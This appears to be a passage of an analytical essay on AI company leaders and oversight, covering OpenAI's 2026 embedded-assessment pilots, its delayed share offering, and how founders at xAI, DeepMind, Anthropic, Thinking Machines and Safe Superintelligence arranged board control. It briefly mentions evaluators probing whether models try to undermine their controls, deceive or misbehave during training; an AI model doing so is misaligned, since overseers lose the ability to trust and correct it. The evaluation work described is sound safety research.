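OpenAI delivered something narrower on November 16, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.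 METR will examine misbehavior during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within that run.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the main complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a manager would probably hesitate. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other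 employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The terms do protect the assessors in some ways. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. These rules make it hard for OpenAI to conceal that it is withholding information, though readers might still not learn what that information is.

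Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to make these agreements. But he thinks they do not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

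OpenAI let METR back in after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack embarrassed the company, which a leader who wanted no outside scrutiny would have had little reason to allow. Yet OpenAI decides whom the assessors may speak to and which records they may see, and the assessors cannot stop a release. Altman made the original pledge on the same day as his main rival, when the public was alarmed and both companies needed to look responsible. The program falls short of his promise, possibly because he was reluctant, because staff worried about trade secrets, or because he made the offer before anyone had worked out the details.

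### The postponed share offering

Altman told Fortune on September 11, 2026, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said he was happy to wait, and that the company had also discussed pausing development when models reach new levels of capability.

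OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Ma cites a New York Times report from June that the company was leaning toward a delay, largely because SpaceX's shares had jumped and then fallen after its public offering. That was before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By late September, OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it could postpone the offering without running short of money. Anthropic was preparing to go public despite the same safety worries.

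Even if safety was the main reason for delaying the listing, the delay also postpones some checks on Altman. A listed company faces constant pressure from shareholders to grow, and avoiding that may help a chief executive who wants to slow down. But a listed company must also publish its accounts and warn investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. The decision is therefore decent evidence that Altman will accept some delay for safety, or at least wants people to think so, but it is almost no evidence about whether he minds being overseen.

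### Earlier jobs

Reports about Altman's earlier career would be useful here because they concern different overseers and a time before AI was worth much, but most are secondhand. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2023 that senior employees at Loopt, the location-sharing start-up Altman ran in his twenties, had twice asked its board to fire him for deceptive and chaotic behavior. The story deserves little weight because its sources were unnamed and the board kept him until the company was sold.

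Al-Sibai's *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired* summarizes a Washington Post report that Graham dismissed Altman from Y Combinator in 2019. Graham publicly denied this in May 2024. He wrote that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI, and that when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm with Altman as chief executive, Graham's wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, told Altman to pick one. Graham added, "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other."

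Graham is a longtime supporter of Altman and may be describing the departure kindly, and an ultimatum can feel a lot like a dismissal to the person who receives it. But Graham was there, and by his account Altman accepted a limit set by the people with authority over him without a fight. That was easier than it would have been at OpenAI in 2023, because he was giving up a job he no longer had time for and keeping the one he wanted.

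## How other AI founders treat the boards above them

Several other founders of companies that aim to build AGI have had to settle who could overrule them. If most of them also sought or kept control, Altman's fight with his board may reflect the job more than it reflects him. The relevant facts in each case are what check existed, who wanted to change it and why, and who was in control afterwards.

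### The 2017 contest for OpenAI

In the summer of 2017, OpenAI was still a charity with about 55 employees. To pay for computing power, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever agreed to set up a for-profit company, then spent six weeks negotiating over who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails and text messages to discredit Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI chose which messages to publish, but some of them are awkward for Altman too.

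Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, and Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about this. He also wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors, with three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. In mid-September he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He said the board would grow to 12 or 16 people and he would end up with about a quarter of the influence, the least he would be comfortable with.

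Musk's terms made that promise hard to rely on. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so on a board of seven, two of his four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and preserved his majority. He may not have noticed this. He wrote that he was very tired, and that in his experience a board of sensible people almost never comes down to a single vote. But if Altman's testimony is right that Musk spoke of passing his control on to his children, he did not expect it to lapse soon.

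On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts." They told Musk that they would give up equity and make themselves "easily firable" to keep working with him. But his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they no longer believed he would give up that control. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated being one. Their main argument was that, whatever he intended, it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let him become a dictator when they could avoid doing so.

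In a part of the same email that Musk's lawyer later showed the court, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and complained that his stated reasons kept changing. They wrote this six years before Sutskever's memo, when neither man had a lawsuit or a rival company to promote. Brockman later resigned in protest at Altman's dismissal. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats the email as an early sign of the later trouble, which seems fair, though the two men were asking Altman what he wanted because they could not tell.

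Some of the best evidence in Altman's favor is in a passage Sutskever and Brockman addressed to Musk. They wrote that Altman had been a real counterbalance to Musk, and that he "stood his ground" on the long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore the subject. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had made them careless. So Altman, whom they suspected of wanting the title too much, was also the one who had resisted giving one man control, though a rival for the job would have done the same.

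Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Altman wrote back, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" This was convenient to tell an angry donor, but it also meant putting off the company Altman had hoped to run. Musk later proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, and left in February 2018 when the others refused. The nonprofit's board kept control, and when Altman became CEO in 2019, its directors could dismiss him.

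### DeepMind and Google

"Honest Thoughts" mentions that its writers and Musk both feared that Demis Hassabis, head of the London AI company DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship." By then, Hassabis had been trying to put an oversight board above his own company.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so Google's executives could overrule DeepMind's founders. According to *When Sundar Pichai made it clear to Demis Hassabis*, Sebastian Mallaby's book on DeepMind says that Hassabis spent over two years negotiating for a semi-independent company inside Alphabet, Google's parent. A "3-3-3" board would have overseen it, presumably with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and outsiders. Hassabis also had a $1 billion plan for walking away. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected the proposal because AI was too central to Google's business to be spun out. The Wall Street Journal reported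 in 2021 that the talks had ended, and that DeepMind's founders had argued that no single company should control such powerful technology.

The founders were asking for a check on their owner, but they would also have gained considerable freedom. If the seats were divided as the name suggests, the outsiders could have sided with DeepMind to outvote Google, which nobody at DeepMind could do before, or with Google to outvote DeepMind. Hassabis was therefore asking for more power than he had but less than full control. Someone who sincerely feared concentrated power might well ask for that, and so might a founder who was tired of answering to an owner.

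His response to Pichai's refusal is more informative. He stayed, although he had prepared a way out, and Google kept final authority. In the summer of 2026, Google changed DeepMind's leadership so that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, reports directly to Pichai. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that employees see this as moving power from London to Google's headquarters in California.

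Hassabis accepted the decision against him and Altman did not, but Pichai had only refused Hassabis something new, whereas OpenAI's directors took away a job Altman already had. Leaving would also have been expensive for Hassabis because Google owned DeepMind's computers and research, while Microsoft was offering Altman a new laboratory for free.

### xAI's abandoned status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a company with a stated duty to society as well as to its shareholders. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, state records show that xAI gave up this status in May 2024, during Musk's legal fight with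 OpenAI. CNBC, which broke the story in 2025, found no sign that xAI had ever published an impact report. A year after the change, Musk's lawyer still called xAI a public benefit corporation in court papers.

The status was a weak check, since it gave nobody the power to dismiss Musk or overrule him. He controlled xAI before and after the change, so dropping the status gained him little except less paperwork. The decision is better evidence that he does not hold himself to the standard he was asking a court to apply to OpenAI. xAI does not appear to have explained it publicly, and a lawyer simplifying the company's obligations before a merger or a funding round could have recommended the change.

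### Anthropic's trust

In 2019, Amodei complained that Altman had given up a safety commitment to please an investor. The company Amodei later founded has gone to unusual lengths to keep investors out of such decisions.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of its directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who hold no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust exists to pursue a purpose, while most trusts exist to benefit particular people. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which at first let the trustees choose one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain major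 steps.

The board now has seven seats, and the trustees can appoint and remove four of the directors. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, but they could in principle appoint four directors who would then dismiss him. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

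For much of 2026 the trust did not have a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the directors before the share offering. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, weeks after Narasimhan joined. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital held the other three seats.

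That made three directors on each side, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. With his sister's and Razavi's votes, Amodei could have won against everyone the trust had appointed. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but if he was allowed to vote, a tie would have been enough to save him. The seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trustees were responsible for filling it, so the delay shows more about how actively they used their power than about what Amodei wanted.

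### The founders' 50.1%

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. To prepare for the sale, its founders had given themselves extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes these as the first extra votes Anthropic's leaders had ever had, and as a way to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders.

The votes come from a single Class F share, held by a company that seven of the founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters but no claim on Anthropic's profits, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears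 once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven can decide how to use the share, and that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no part in it.

Each of the seven owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic put another 846.8 million shares, roughly 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. On those figures, the seven together own about 10% of Anthropic and cast just over half the votes.

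The founders' votes decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. Before the offering, common shareholders elected two of those directors, the Amodeis, and outside investors elected the third, Razavi. The founders can now choose the third director, and the millions of new shareholders cannot outvote them on the other two. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to overrule the trust's choice of the other four directors.

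They have another way to resist the trust. 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a rule about the "designated" director, one of the trust's four. If the trustees appoint this director, or remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption to put Daniela Amodei on it.

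In a serious dispute, this rule could decide who wins. The founders choose three directors and the trustees can freely choose three, which leaves the designated director with the deciding vote. If that director sided with the founders, the trustees could choose a replacement only with the agreement of a committee that includes one of the founders, or with the support of the staff. The staff might side with the founders too, as 97% of OpenAI's employees demanded that Altman come back during its crisis.

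### Self-restraint or founder control

The trust is the main reason to think that Anthropic's founders have restrained themselves. They created a body they do not formally control and let it appoint most of the people who can dismiss them, which very few successful founders have done. Amodei has only one of seven votes in the founders' company, and would need three colleagues to agree before he could use the Class F share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, so the share's purpose is probably not financial. In its prospectus, Anthropic explains the share by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission."

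The special share can also protect the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without its consent. If the Class F votes count toward that supermajority, impatient investors cannot abolish the trust without the founders' help.

People who see founder control here can point to the trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studies AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the whole design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Existing trustees choose later ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to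 become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he had been lenient with the company, but trustees who might one day want a job there have a reason not to antagonize its managers.

Secrecy makes these doubts hard to settle. In October 2026 loops noted that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a second contract that might constrain how the trustees appoint directors. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), made a similar complaint two weeks later. It is also unclear who would have the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Frazier saw nothing in the prospectus that sends such decisions to the board, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has explicit power to stop a release.

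The founders' extra votes alone are weak evidence of whether they want power. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, so founders with ordinary motives evidently want extra votes too. The trust is rarer and therefore stronger evidence, and it suggests that in 2023 the founders were willing to let someone overrule them. By 2026 they wanted more protection, but mainly from shareholders. The rule about the designated director is the only part of the design that protects them from the trust, and the part Anthropic most needs to explain.

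The trust resembles Altman's private pact with Brockman and Sutskever in that the people under oversight helped pick their overseers. Unlike the pact, the trust has legal force and is public.

### What Murati and Sutskever arranged for themselves

The two people who put together the written case against Altman now run their own companies. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and raised about $2 billion within months. The Information and the Financial Times reported that year that her board vote outweighed those of all the other directors combined. By one account, it equals the number of other directors plus one. The founding team reportedly also has shares with 100 times the usual votes and has let her cast those votes.

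If these reports are right, Murati has far more formal power than Altman has ever had at OpenAI. Her directors can question her but not overrule her, and they cannot dismiss her unless an unpublished rule excludes her from the vote. In 2023 she took her complaints about Altman to people with the power to act on them, but an executive at Thinking Machines with the same complaints about Murati would have nobody like that to go to.

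This does not make her a hypocrite, because she complained about Altman's management, not his power. She might also have decided after the 2023 crisis never to let a board endanger her own company, as Cirne apparently did after his first board replaced him.

Sutskever's case is harder to assess because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has not made public who sits on its board, how votes are divided or whether anyone could dismiss him. He founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they promised a business model that would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Gross was chief executive until he left for Meta in the summer of 2025, and Sutskever then took the job. Meta had also tried to buy the company, but Sutskever made it clear that he would rather keep it independent.

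In 2017 Sutskever offered to make himself easy to fire, though this was a concession to Musk, a wealthy partner he wanted to keep. He may have made himself easy to fire at Safe Superintelligence. But he has argued in writing that nobody should build a structure that lets one person become a dictator, so it is reasonable to expect him to say how his own company prevents that.

### What so few cases can show

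| Company | Existing check | Who wanted what, and the reason given | Who held control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | The nonprofit's board | Musk wanted a majority, which he said would be temporary; his co-founders refused | The nonprofit's board |
| DeepMind, to 2021 | Google's executives | The founders wanted an oversight board, so that no single company would control AGI | Google |
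| xAI, 2024 | A yearly outside assessment and report | xAI dropped it without a public reason | Musk |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A trust that appoints four of seven directors | The founders wanted extra votes, to protect the mission from shareholders | The trust for four seats, the founders for three |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Directors who reportedly cannot outvote Murati | Murati had this from early on; no public reason | Murati |
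| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Not public | Sutskever is chief executive; the votes are not public |

Four founders or founding teams can be compared with Altman, leaving out Sutskever, whose arrangements are unknown. Musk, Murati and Anthropic's founders sought or kept substantial control, while Hassabis asked for a board that he would not have dominated. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. Even if they were a random sample of AI founders, the 95% confidence interval for the share who seek or keep such control would run from about 20% to 99%.

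These founders are not a random sample either. Reporters write about AI companies with unusual structures or public quarrels, and founders who quietly lost their jobs do not appear in the table. The founders in the table also did not choose independently, because each was partly reacting to the last arrangement that had gone wrong. Musk helped start OpenAI partly out of fear of what Hassabis might do at Google, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI unhappy with how Altman ran it, and Murati had lived through the 2023 crisis.

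Even if most founders of AGI companies seek control, the table cannot show whether the position makes them seek it or the field attracts people who like power. If the position is the cause, Altman's behavior is weak evidence about his own wish for power. But if the field attracts such people, we should start with a higher estimate of how much he likes power, as we should for the other founders.

The cases are more useful against the argument that only an unusually power-hungry leader would want protection from a board. At least two former colleagues who complained about Altman, Amodei and Murati, now have a share in voting rights of a kind he lacks. Anyone who counts his efforts to secure his position as evidence of a power motive has to count theirs too.

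But nearly all of this is about how founders design checks on their own power, whereas Altman's critics mostly complain about how he behaved under one. He was good at designing them. In November 2015 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Seven years later the company launched ChatGPT without telling its directors. Nobody thought ChatGPT was that dangerous, so he did not break the promise, but the board can't judge whether a release is dangerous if it doesn't know about it.

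None of the other founders has faced what Altman faced in November 2023. No board has publicly tried to dismiss Amodei, Murati or Sutskever from the companies they now run, and no trustee has publicly overruled Anthropic's founders. The closest parallel is Hassabis, who lost an argument with DeepMind's owner and carried on in his job. There is also no public record of how candid these founders are with their directors, and candor was Toner and McCauley's main complaint about Altman. Outsiders learned about Altman's dealings with his board only because the board dismissed him and Musk later sued.
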